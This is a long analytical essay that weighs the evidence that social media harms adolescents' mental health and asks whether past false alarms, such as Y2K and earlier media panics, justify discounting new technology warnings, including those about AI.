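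These findings are only partly comparable, because Gallup, whose polls the happiness report uses, interviews people aged 15 and over, so most of its "young people" are older than the group Haidt worries about. But if similar use goes with such different outcomes, social media can't be a sufficient cause. Either something else lowered young people's spirits in the English-speaking countries, or something about life there makes the platforms more harmful.

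The American timing does not fit perfectly either. Teenage suicides began to rise in about 2008, before most teenagers had smartphones. The share of American adolescents of both sexes with a major depressive episode fell from about 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, even though they were still using social media. The end of the pandemic may explain that fall, so the fall is weak evidence for either side.

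As with the earlier panics in Orben's cycle, the alarm itself is no evidence either way.

### Why the surveys disagree

A researcher using a large survey can combine its questions in thousands of defensible ways and publish the combination that gives a striking result. To avoid this common problem, Orben and Przybylski used specification curve analysis, which runs a very wide range of the defensible combinations and reports all the results.

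The method's results still depend on which measures are combined. Many of their combinations grouped social media with television and computer games, girls with boys, and depression with general satisfaction. A later re-analysis of the same surveys looked separately at girls and social media, and found associations with poor mental health of between 0.11 and 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Very roughly, that corresponds to 1% to 6% of the differences in mental health between girls. Haidt and Rausch make the same complaint about a review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues. It found almost no link between social media and overall well-being (0.01), but a link of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. Social media use was also linked to better scores on other parts of the overall measure, such as social well-being.

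The narrower analyses match the warning more closely, because it was always mainly about girls, social media and depression. Twenge had singled out girls before these analyses appeared, so the results are less likely to come from dividing the data until some group showed a strong association.

"At most 0.4%" also sounds smaller than it is. If a quarter of teenagers are heavy users, and heavy use accounts for 0.4% of the differences in mental health, heavy users would score about 0.15 standard deviations worse than the rest. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and about two-thirds of people score within one of the average.) If doctors counted the worst-off tenth of teenagers as depressed, that would include about 12% of heavy users and 9% of everyone else. In some surveys, the difference is much larger. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five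 hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than an hour.

None of this shows whether heavy use or depression came first. Haidt and Rausch reply to Odgers that the three studies she cited do not support her, and that recent studies following adolescents over time mostly find that heavy use comes before depression, though they accept that some find effects in both directions. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* tests the two hypotheses against six such studies. The Manchester result is a serious counterexample, and another survey is unlikely to settle the question. When researchers have compared the usual survey methods with an experiment on the same people, as in the Facebook study below, the surveys have been wrong in directions that nobody could have predicted.

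### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in stages, until it opened to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this timetable as a natural experiment. They combined the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. They then compared how students' answers changed at colleges that had just received Facebook with how they changed over the same period at colleges that did not have it yet. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between colleges and of events that affected all students at once.

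After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health among students rose by 0.085 standard deviations. The economists equate this to a rise in depression from 25 to 27 students in every hundred. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics already put them at risk, and more of those students went into therapy or took antidepressants.

Braghieri and colleagues think the cause was unflattering comparison with other students. The effect was larger for students who might have felt left out, such as those living off campus or outside the fraternities and sororities. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their classmates drank, but not about their use of other drugs, which fits what people were posting at the time.

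This is the best evidence that social media can damage mental health, because it covers whole communities and doesn't rely on volunteers giving up social media. But the students were adults, and *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the site they joined had no feed of content and no general photo sharing. The economists also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the later rise in severe depression among college students, under assumptions they call relatively strong. Any such estimate applies an effect measured on the Facebook of 2005 to a very different later internet.

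Haidt and Rausch add four studies of the spread of fast internet in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, all of which found that mental health worsened, especially among young women and girls. They found one study with the opposite result, in which broadband in the United States between 2000 and 2008 was associated with fewer suicides, probably because it helped local economies. All of these studies measure the effects of fast internet as a whole, and social media is only one part of its use.

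### Paying people to leave

In the experiment that paid Americans to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, participants also reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying away for six weeks. The others got $25 for staying away for one week, so that everybody believed they were taking part in a study of leaving.

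Those who left Facebook for the full six weeks felt better by 0.060 standard deviations, and those who left Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of outcomes it had tested. Young people's scores on a different index of this kind fell by 0.37 standard deviations in the fourteen years to 2022, about six times the Facebook gain.

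No participant was under 18. The gain from leaving Instagram appeared mainly among women aged 18 to 24, which fits Haidt's account, but the gain from leaving Facebook appeared mainly among people over 35, which does not. The team had not planned either comparison in advance. People who left Instagram also spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if teenagers spent that time away from their phones.

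Smaller experiments often find larger gains. Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues pooled 32 of them, with 5,544 participants, and found improvements of 0.19 standard deviations in depression and 0.28 in anxiety. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an improvement of 0.088, which is compatible with no effect. Haidt and Rausch object that Ferguson included breaks of only a day or two. In Ferguson's data, breaks of under a week made people feel worse, perhaps because they missed the apps, while longer breaks made them feel better by about 0.16. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a further review in which people who gave up the platforms felt no better and no worse. That review measured mood and satisfaction with life, which one would expect to change less than symptoms of depression.

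People who agree to give up social media know they have done it, and many expect to feel better. Harvard Gazette's *Social media detox boosts mental health, but nuances stand out* (2025) reports that symptoms of depression fell by 24.8% among young adults who took a week off, and that the lead researcher saw "wildly different reactions". But ICT&health's *One-week social media pause linked to better mental well-being* notes that the study had no randomised control group, so it could not account for some volunteers who would have felt better that week anyway.

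Meta ran its own experiment in 2020. Documents from a lawsuit show that users who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. They also show that Meta stopped the work and dismissed the result as tainted by hostile press coverage. Meta's explanation could be right, because bad publicity could lead people to expect relief, but it would have been more convincing if Meta had published the study and run a better one. In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Orben and a colleague complain that technology companies obstruct outsiders' access to the data they would need to run such a study themselves.

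### From a small average to a large harm

Haidt and Rausch argue that even an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations matters a great deal. They use a questionnaire on which the average score is 51, the standard deviation is seven, and a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores are normally distributed, 7.7% of people score below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a point and a half, 5.0% would, about a third fewer.

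The arithmetic is correct, but it applies a result from short experiments, mostly on adults, to all young people permanently. With the gain that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook, 6.8% would still be below the line, a reduction of about a ninth.

Both versions assume that everybody benefits equally. Suppose instead that social media makes no difference to 90 teenagers in every hundred and worsens the mental health of the other ten by 0.8 standard deviations, more than twice the decline of 0.37 mentioned above. The average decline would be 0.08 (10 × 0.8 ÷ 100), which most researchers would call small. But if the same proportions held for the 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 who, by Haidt and Rausch's estimate, use social media, 3.9 million of them would be seriously harmed. The average would also be the same if 15 in every hundred lost 0.8 and five gained 0.8, perhaps because those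 five had found friends online whom they could not find at school.

We can't tell from an average which of these is true, because nobody can observe how any single participant would have fared in the other condition. Researchers can look for types of people who react more strongly, but they need very large samples, and the largest experiment did not include young adolescents.

Experiments in which individuals quit social media on their own also miss effects on groups. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) distinguishes the effect of one person leaving while everyone else stays from the effect of everyone leaving together. Suppose a girl scores 20 on a scale of distress when her whole school uses an app, 19 if she alone quits, and 14 if the whole school quits. An experiment in which she alone quits would find a benefit of 1 point, but she would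 gain 6 points if the whole school quit. If quitting alone meant that she no longer heard about parties, her score might rise to 21, and the experiment would suggest that the app was good for her.

Felton lists several ways other people's social media use could affect a girl who stays off it. Friends can show her posts at lunch, their low moods can spread to her, or they may stop meeting in person. News organisations may also publish gloomier stories because those are the ones people share. The experiments also differ from Haidt's claim in that they study people who quit, often after years of use, by which time they may already have formed a habit of comparing themselves with others. The experiments usually last a few weeks, while a teenager may use the platforms for years.

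This argument defends Haidt's theory against the small experimental results, but it isn't evidence for the theory. Felton says he does not endorse the theory wholesale. Some effects on the group could also be good, for example if widespread use pressures companies to remove harmful posts.

Braghieri and colleagues measured what happened when a whole community joined, and their estimate of 0.085 is not much larger than the results for individuals who leave. If group effects were many times greater than individual ones, they should have appeared at colleges where nearly everyone joined Facebook. Haidt can answer that the early Facebook was a milder product and that college students were past the sensitive age. He may be right, but nobody has yet tested this on 12-year-olds.

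To do so, researchers would have to change what whole groups of friends do. Orben is helping to lead such a trial in Bradford, in northern England. It assigns entire year groups at ten secondary schools either to limit their social media use or to carry on as before. About 4,000 pupils are due to take part, and the first results should appear in 2027.

### Panels and juries

In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues published an attempt to settle the matter by asking more than 120 researchers for their views on 26 claims. Well over 90% agreed that adolescents' mental health had declined in several Western countries, and that heavy use of phones and social media is correlated with sleep problems. They also agreed that the evidence for remedies such as age limits and school phone bans was still preliminary. The agreement was mostly about trends and correlations, which were never the main point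 of dispute. Critics objected that people who already believed in the harm were more likely to join such a panel.

Official bodies have not agreed either. In 2024 the US Surgeon General called for warning labels on social media, while a committee of the National Academies of Sciences found that research did not show it was changing adolescents' health across the population. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, examined three prominent expert reports on the subject and found that they had less than 1% of their sources in common, so a reader who relied on any one of them would have seen only a small part of the research. Przybylski has a side in this dispute, but readers can check the count against the reports' reference lists.

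Civil juries use a different standard and ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. Haidt and Rausch want the public to use this standard too. They think a mistaken restriction would do little harm, because children would only have to wait until 16 to open an account. That underrates what some teenagers would lose. In the American survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 52% of teenagers said that social media made them feel more accepted or supported in hard times. But in a poll conducted for Haidt and Rausch, nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 27 said they wished TikTok had never existed.

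In 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of young users, according to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026). The Los Angeles case concerned one young woman and the design of the platforms, including features that keep people scrolling. Lawyers concentrate on design because American law largely protects the companies from liability for what their users post. A verdict like this can establish that a particular product harmed a particular person, but not how many other people the product harmed or whether it caused the national trend. A trial can also reveal documents that no researcher would otherwise see.

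### Phones at school

School phone bans are easier to study than social media because schools adopt them at different times. The results so far are mixed. Sara Abrahamsson found that girls in Norwegian schools with bans made fewer visits to specialists for psychological symptoms and got better marks. In Florida, David Figlio and Umut Özek found that suspensions rose in a ban's first year and test scores improved in its second. But Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools and found no difference in mental well-being between schools that restricted phones and those that allowed them. Pupils at the schools with restrictions used their phones less during the school day, but their total use was about the same.

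The English result shows why these studies can't settle the larger dispute. A ban from nine to three doesn't restrict phone use in the evening and at night, when it is most likely to reduce teenagers' sleep. The bans also cover games and messages, not only social media. If lessons improve, a school has good reason to keep its ban, whether or not social media causes depression.

### Australia's age limit

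On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to require the major platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law covers Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube, among others. It punishes companies that fail to take reasonable steps, but not children or their parents. By mid-January the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

*Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (Xinhua, 2026) reports on a British Medical Journal study of 408 adolescents, who were surveyed before Australia's ban took effect and three months later. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Depending on the platform, 15% to 19% of the adolescents had used a fake account, and 9% to 29% had used somebody else's. About a third had not encountered any age check. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds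 but stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds.

Some critics had feared that children would move elsewhere. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that nearly 22% of children were using Pinterest, and that their use of AI chatbots had not changed significantly. They had little reason to move while the old platforms still worked.

These studies measure how well the law is working, but they provide little evidence on whether social media is harmful. If at most 15% of children stopped using the platforms, and stopping improved their mental health by 0.2 standard deviations, the average for all children would rise by at most 0.03 standard deviations. A survey of 408 people could not detect a change that small. Kraut's team had the same difficulty in Pittsburgh when most of the families without free internet service bought their own. Neither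 flat nor falling depression figures in Australia next year would therefore settle whether Haidt is right about social media.

Short follow-up is another problem. *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids* (Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026) discusses a Stanford report that also looked at young people three months after the law began. That is long enough to count closed accounts, but too short to learn what happens to children who reach 16 without ever having had one, the group the law was mainly meant to help. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research suggesting that a later start helps, and that parents and schools may matter as much as limits on access. Parents who make their children wait probably differ from other parents in many ways, so this research is only weak evidence that waiting itself helps.

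Better enforcement would still leave researchers without an Australian region for comparison, because the law began across the whole country on the same day. They could compare children just under 16 with those just over, but the two groups often share classrooms and friends. Comparing Australia with New Zealand would avoid that overlap, but the comparison would be reliable only if nothing else changed in either country.

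### What would change minds

The evidence already supports part of the warning. Harassment and sexual approaches are common and harmful, and heavy use probably makes some teenagers, especially girls, more depressed. Social media could plausibly have been a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health in the 2010s, but this is unproven because the measured effects are small and the pattern is not consistent across countries.

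The Bradford trial could change minds on both sides. If whole year groups cut their use substantially and felt no better, Haidt would lose his best explanation for the small effects found in experiments on individuals, though he could still say that the trial was too short or the children already too old. If they improved several times as much as people who quit while their friends stay on, Orben and Przybylski's small correlations would no longer be a good reason to doubt the harm.

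The claim about history needs a different test, and governments may soon provide one unintentionally. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have all moved towards limits like Australia's. If the limits start in different years and are enforced well enough to stop children from using older siblings' accounts, researchers can compare children in countries that have limits with children in countries still waiting for them, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges. Haidt's theory predicts that depression among young girls should fall in each country in the order the limits take effect, while Odgers's predicts that troubled children will be about as troubled as before.

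## What past false alarms say about the next warning

The Bradford trial's first results are not due until 2027, but parents and governments have to decide what to do about social media before then. People who must judge a warning without good evidence often turn to history. They reason that critics of earlier technologies were usually wrong, so the latest critics probably are too.

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* gives a popular version of this argument. It moves from de Strata and Plato to Malesherbes, an eighteenth-century French statesman who worried that people were getting their news from papers instead of the pulpit, and then to radio, television, smartphones and AI. But the article mainly shows that opponents rarely stop a technology, and they can fail to stop it and still be right about its dangers. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines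 in the 1810s, faced about 12,000 soldiers and lost. The same article says that wages and living standards failed to rise for about three decades while profits rose, so they had good reason to fear for their livelihoods.

### The best case for discounting an alarm

Kallel and El Louadi make a more careful case in assessing a theoretical model by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. In the model, people who rely on AI stop adding to shared knowledge, until the AI has less to draw on as well. Kallel and El Louadi weigh the model against a long run of confident predictions of mental decline, each of which they say people and institutions falsified by adapting. They argue that this record should lower the prior, the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence for it. They do not think the record refutes the model, because they regard AI as different from earlier tools.

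The form of the argument is sound. A doctor who has examined forty patients convinced that their headaches meant a brain tumour, and found no tumours, should start with a low estimate of the chance that the forty-first has one. The argument is stronger if people tend to overrate new dangers, because that would explain why the alarms kept proving false and give a reason to expect more false alarms. Orben's cycle offers some support for this, since the pressures it describes produce alarm whether or not a medium does harm.

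But the doctor counted every patient and found out what was wrong with each one, which nobody has done for technologies. Kallel and El Louadi's list includes writing, printing and the internet, where the critics' record is mixed, so "each subsequently falsified" is too strong. They also don't explain how they chose their cases.

The estimated chance that the next warning will come true can depend heavily on which past warnings are counted. Suppose someone starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. By a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace, the chance that the next warning will come true is then the number that came true plus one, divided by the total number of warnings plus two. After ten failures in a row, that is 1 in 12, or about 8%. If the list left out three warnings that came true, the chance should have been 4 in 15, or about 27%.

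### Coffee, tobacco and hand-picked cases

Scott Alexander made the best-known reply to this kind of argument in a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, after people had compared fears of AI with old fears of coffee. He parodies the comparison by arguing that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish, AI is also a kind of fish. He then considers a stronger version, in which the coffee story is a reminder of many other panics that came to nothing. He answers that people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which killed or poisoned great numbers of people. Anyone who wants to use the panics as a general rule must first show that needless worry is more common than neglect. Alexander thinks that nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible to show. Appeals to human bias have the same problem, because people can cite either a tendency to panic or a tendency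 to ignore danger.

He also finds the mistake on his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had liked this story, but he admits that it has much the same form as the coffee story. At most, it should unsettle someone completely certain that something is impossible.

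Leaded petrol is an even better example than Alexander suggests, because it did have early critics. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Someone who dismissed his warning by listing earlier scares would have been badly wrong.

In the 2025 essay "The Doomers Were Right", algon33 argues that critics of books, coffee houses, textile machines, easier divorce and the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons predicted real changes. Readers objected that these examples were hand-picked, just as the usual lists of false alarms are, and disputed some of them. Worried parents thought Dungeons & Dragons would lead children to devil worship, which it did not. algon33 counts the parents as partly right because hardly anyone now minds a devil or an orc as the hero of a story.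 This rewords the parents' warning after the fact, and almost any warning can be made to come true that way.

Another reader pointed out that the events critics blame are often part of a trend that had already begun. A country that relaxes its divorce law has usually already become more tolerant of divorce, so the law doesn't cause all the divorces that follow. This is the second of the four questions, and algon33 mostly skips it.

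The most useful objection was that warnings of cultural loss differ from warnings of catastrophe. Warnings of cultural loss often come true by the critic's own standards, partly because later generations stop caring about what they have lost. Predictions of the end of the world have all failed, but that is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. People do survive smaller catastrophes, and Alexander notes that some events that killed millions, such as the Second World War, were correctly predicted. We can therefore learn very little about a warning of mass death from a record of false alarms about children's reading.

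A comparison of two technologies should also say what they have in common. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) separates the consequences that follow from how a technology works from those that depend on people's choices. Printing necessarily produces many identical copies, but the split in the Church also depended on translators and on princes willing to protect reformers. On this view, Perotti's complaint that printing repeats a mistake in every copy applies fairly well to a faulty software update that reaches millions of computers, while the religious wars are a much worse guide to what software will do.

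### How much a warning tells us

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows that frequent false alarms make a warning weaker evidence of harm. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 new technologies are seriously harmful, and critics warn about 90 of those 100. How much we learn from a warning then depends on how often critics also warn about the 900 harmless ones.

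| | Critics warn about 80% of harmless technologies | Critics warn about 20% of harmless technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a warning | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless, with a warning | 720 | 180 |
| **Chance of harm after a warning** | 90 ÷ 810 = 11% | 90 ÷ 270 = 33% |
| Harmful, no warning | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless, no warning | 180 | 720 |
| **Chance of harm without a warning** | 10 ÷ 190 = 5% | 10 ÷ 730 = 1.4% |

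In the first column, critics complain about nearly everything, so a warning raises the chance of harm only from 10% to 11%. Someone who says "people always say that" is right to learn almost nothing from the warning, but should still put the chance of harm at 10% rather than zero, because frequent false alarms don't make a technology any safer.

Whether an 11% chance of harm is low enough to ignore depends on the costs of the harm and of preventing it. Suppose the harm would cost 100 and a precaution that prevents it costs 20. At 11%, the expected loss is 11, so the precaution isn't worth taking. At 33%, the expected loss is 33, so it is. If the precaution costs only 5, it is worth taking even at 11%. People who take precautions at 33% are right to do so, even though the precautions will prove unnecessary about two times out of three.

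These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for information technologies. *Regulatorisch Falsch Positive* (Greiner, 2023) similarly compares official risk assessment to a diagnostic test, but a medical test has known error rates because doctors have tried it on people whose condition they could check.

Warnings also differ in quality. In 1996, Young and Yung described how a ransomware attacker would lock the files and collect the money. Few harmless technologies attract a warning that detailed, so such a warning should count for much more than a general complaint that computers are bad for society.

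### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The nearest thing to a systematic count is the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 by the European Environment Agency, a European Union body. It contains 14 case studies of hazards to health and the environment, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* describes as studies of technologies that had unwelcome consequences. The volume's conclusions mention some harms that nobody could have foreseen, and others that came after authorities had ignored "loud and late" warnings. Case studies like these can show how authorities come to ignore a warning, but not how often warnings are right, because the editors picked cases where something had gone wrong.

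The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes Hansen and Tickner's review of 88 alleged false alarms. The editors included it because they had asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary and received none that they considered suitable. An earlier version of the review appeared in a journal as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

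To find the cases, Hansen and Tickner searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts. A few books supplied most of the 88. They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies, or by national agencies and journals where no international review existed. Besides requiring that a government had acted, they wanted at least "high confidence" that the danger was absent, which on their scale means 67% or more. The list at the end of Hansen and Tickner's chapter sorts the cases like this:

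| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody imposed rules | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Sceptics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

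Four out of 88 is less than 5%, but the number would be higher without the rule that a government must have acted on the alarm. Large studies have found no link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, yet many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner leave this case out because health agencies never restricted the vaccine, although for most purposes it is a harmful false alarm. Adding all eleven unregulated cases would bring the total to 15, or 17%, but that would overcount false alarms, because one of the eleven is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

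The standard of proof also makes false alarms harder to find. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that Hansen and Tickner were far less strict about calling a risk real. He says they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical links as proven causes. If he is right, their review would have found few false alarms however many there were. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that people could check it. But the dispute leaves their main figure very uncertain.

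Two of their four false alarms were about diseases rather than technologies. American officials expected a maize disease to return in 1971 and swine flu to spread in 1976, but neither did the damage they feared. The other two were the warning labels on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people, and officials' long reluctance to allow irradiated food.

Acting on a false alarm can be a reasonable decision, as President Ford's response to swine flu shows. After a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a virus similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss that large, a 2% chance of a pandemic would have justified the price. This calculation leaves out the vaccine's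 side effects, which turned out to include a rare nerve disease. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the advisory committee never properly discussed his idea.

Hansen and Tickner think false alarms do less lasting damage than neglected dangers, because governments can quickly correct a needless rule. This happened with swine flu, when the vaccinations stopped within a year, but American regulators went about twenty years without granting new approvals for irradiated food.

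Only two of the review's 88 cases, mobile phones and computer screens, clearly concern information technology. Both are about physical health, and none of the 88 is about memory, morals or politics. The review's definition of a false alarm would also exclude most of the old media panics. For example, American comics publishers censored themselves, so Wertham's warning could not have counted as a false alarm even if someone had proved comics harmless.

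### The year 2000 bug

The famous warning about the Y2K bug did lead to action on a huge scale. To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 00 as 1900. A program that subtracted a birth year of 50 from 00 could calculate that a customer was minus 50 years old. Some people expected wrong bills and late pensions, while others expected chips in power stations, lifts and aircraft to fail together and bring down modern society. The director of the UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) called Y2K "the first global challenge caused by information technology".

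Governments and companies spent about $300 billion preparing for the year 2000 date change, according to The Conversation. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2017) estimates $500 billion. Very little happened when the date changed. Managers of the repair programmes met later in January 2000, and Umpleby reports that they judged 80% of the failures insignificant. Another 16% caused brief interruptions and 4% caused significant ones. Newsday mentions hundreds of incidents, including problems at more than a dozen nuclear power plants.

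American senators took the quiet New Year as proof of success, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem subtitled its report *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) "Crisis Averted". Many other people decided the bug had been a hoax. The economist W. Brian Arthur made fun of them in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000) with a story about a German town that hires rat preventers before the year 1000. No rats appear, and the city fathers summon the preventers to complain about the expense.

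The city fathers may have had a point, though. There would have been no rats whether the preventers had done their job or no rats had been coming. To tell the difference, someone would have had to look at a town that hired no preventers.

### Countries that prepared little

The Australian economist John Quiggin had argued in newspaper columns before 2000 that most organisations should wait and fix Y2K faults as they appeared. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, bases his case on countries and firms that did little to prepare. Italy's official committee on the Y2K bug did not meet until February 1999, and a British business group advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany around New Year. Eastern European countries largely ignored the problem, and many small American firms were not ready. According to Nextgov (1999), Russia's defence ministry had decided it had no time for the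 line-by-line checks the Americans were making. None of these countries or firms had serious trouble.

Quiggin also thinks people could have predicted this. The consultancy Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year. That implied roughly twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio implied there would be none in 2000.

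Defenders of the spending usually reply that the unprepared countries had fewer computers. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the research company IDC thought the world had overspent by $70 billion. The head of New Zealand's programme, he reported, rejected the figure because it relied on comparisons with places like Bulgaria and Vietnam. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that people in developing countries were more used to coping when things went wrong. Quiggin accepts this defence for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He also points out that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, since the bug was mostly in old programs.

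Umpleby has a better explanation for Italy. Multinational companies needed Italian electricity and telephones, so they had been working with the utilities without telling the government. The government's Y2K coordinator had no office, staff or budget for several months, and when he began calling the important utilities, they told him "It's been fixed." In Russia and Ukraine, the systems that monitored nuclear reactors really were vulnerable in the spring of 1999. Local engineers repaired the essential equipment with American and European help, and staff ran some coal and gas plants by hand.

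Several countries thought to be unprepared had prepared more than outsiders knew. John Hamre, the American deputy defence secretary, acknowledged this in a news report reposted by the Cult Education Institute, saying his analysts might have assumed that the rest of the world did business as Americans did.

Countries that did little themselves benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Down To Earth says that software companies sent their corrections all over the world, which protected people in South Korea and Russia. Engineers who started late could also look up which equipment was faulty instead of testing everything. Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait too, if waiting worked so well for Italy. Not every country could have waited, because somebody had to find the faults first. But by 1999 others had found most of them, so Australia could probably have saved a good deal of money by waiting.

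The Gambia is a rare exception. *Rankin On Thursday* reports that it had major problems on the night, and argues that one such country is enough to prove the bug was real. That is correct, but the example doesn't show how much the rest of the world should have spent.

Small firms support Quiggin's argument better than whole countries do, because they operated in the same economies as the large firms that spent heavily on fixing the Y2K bug. According to an American government report he quotes, more than 70% of companies had already had faults from the bug before New Year, and the public had noticed almost none of them. The bug was evidently common and usually easy to fix.

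An engineer could test a particular system directly, without arguing from history, by making a copy, setting its clock to the last minute of 1999 and waiting. People who did this found serious faults. A software engineer who had worked on medical laboratories' systems describes some in a comment on a later essay by Quiggin. The faults would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Some of those samples were urgent and would not keep.

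The warning was therefore correct about many large systems that depended on dates. The prediction that society would collapse was almost certainly a false alarm, because far fewer hidden chips depended on the date than people had feared. The amount of money wasted is much harder to judge. Quiggin thinks most of the spending was wasted, while IDC's estimate of $70 billion would put the waste at between a seventh and a quarter of the total, depending on which total is right. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and its government's published account of the programme was 17 pages long. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that almost no serious research has compared the costs with the benefits.

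He has a good explanation for the overspending. Managers who advised waiting would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if anything failed. Repairing everything carried no such risk, because a quiet New Year would look like a success. Consultants were also selling the repairs. Manufacturers of leaded petrol, by contrast, profited as long as nobody acted. Hansen and Tickner describe regulators who are reluctant to acknowledge a hazard because the public will then expect them to deal with it and the industry will accuse them of causing hysteria. Before deciding whether people are probably overreacting to a warning, it helps to know who will pay if they act on it and who will be blamed if they don't.

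A bug similar to Y2K is due in January 2038. Many computers count time in seconds from the start of 1970, and any count stored as a signed 32-bit number will then pass the largest value it can hold. Engineers have already started replacing the 32-bit counts. If a government left a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired, it could compare their failures with those of repaired systems, which nobody arranged to do in 1999.

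## Why consequences are hard to see while a technology is young

Most of the harms of printing, radio and the internet followed from what people chose to do with them, which is much harder to predict than a technical fault. Engineers know what an unrepaired 32-bit clock will do in January 2038 because the fault follows from arithmetic, but nobody could have predicted the witch trials by inspecting Gutenberg's press. If people wait until the consequences are obvious, though, the technology may by then be very difficult to change.

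David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and later writers called it the Collingridge dilemma.

### The dilemma of control

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued that we understand the material world deeply but know very little about how using that knowledge affects society. An engineer can calculate how fast a car will go, but no comparable science predicts how many families will move out of town once they own one. The effects also depend on what the technology becomes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a young technology is still changing and its effects become evident only as people adjust their behaviour around it.

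One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, which worried most about the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. People could see the dust and knew how to deal with it. The commissioners could not have predicted suburbs, traffic jams and smog with enough confidence to justify restricting a machine that few people owned.

Collingridge wrote that by the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling review his reasons in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The most important is entrenchment, meaning that other things have adjusted to the technology. *Momentum*, a note on the history of large technical systems, gives the example of American cities, where people with cars moved to distant suburbs and the old bus and trolley services closed. Homes there are now too spread out for public transport to be practical,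 even for people who want it back. Collingridge studied another case, leaded petrol. Carmakers had designed engines that needed high-octane fuel, and refiners used lead to supply it, so neither could easily change without the other.

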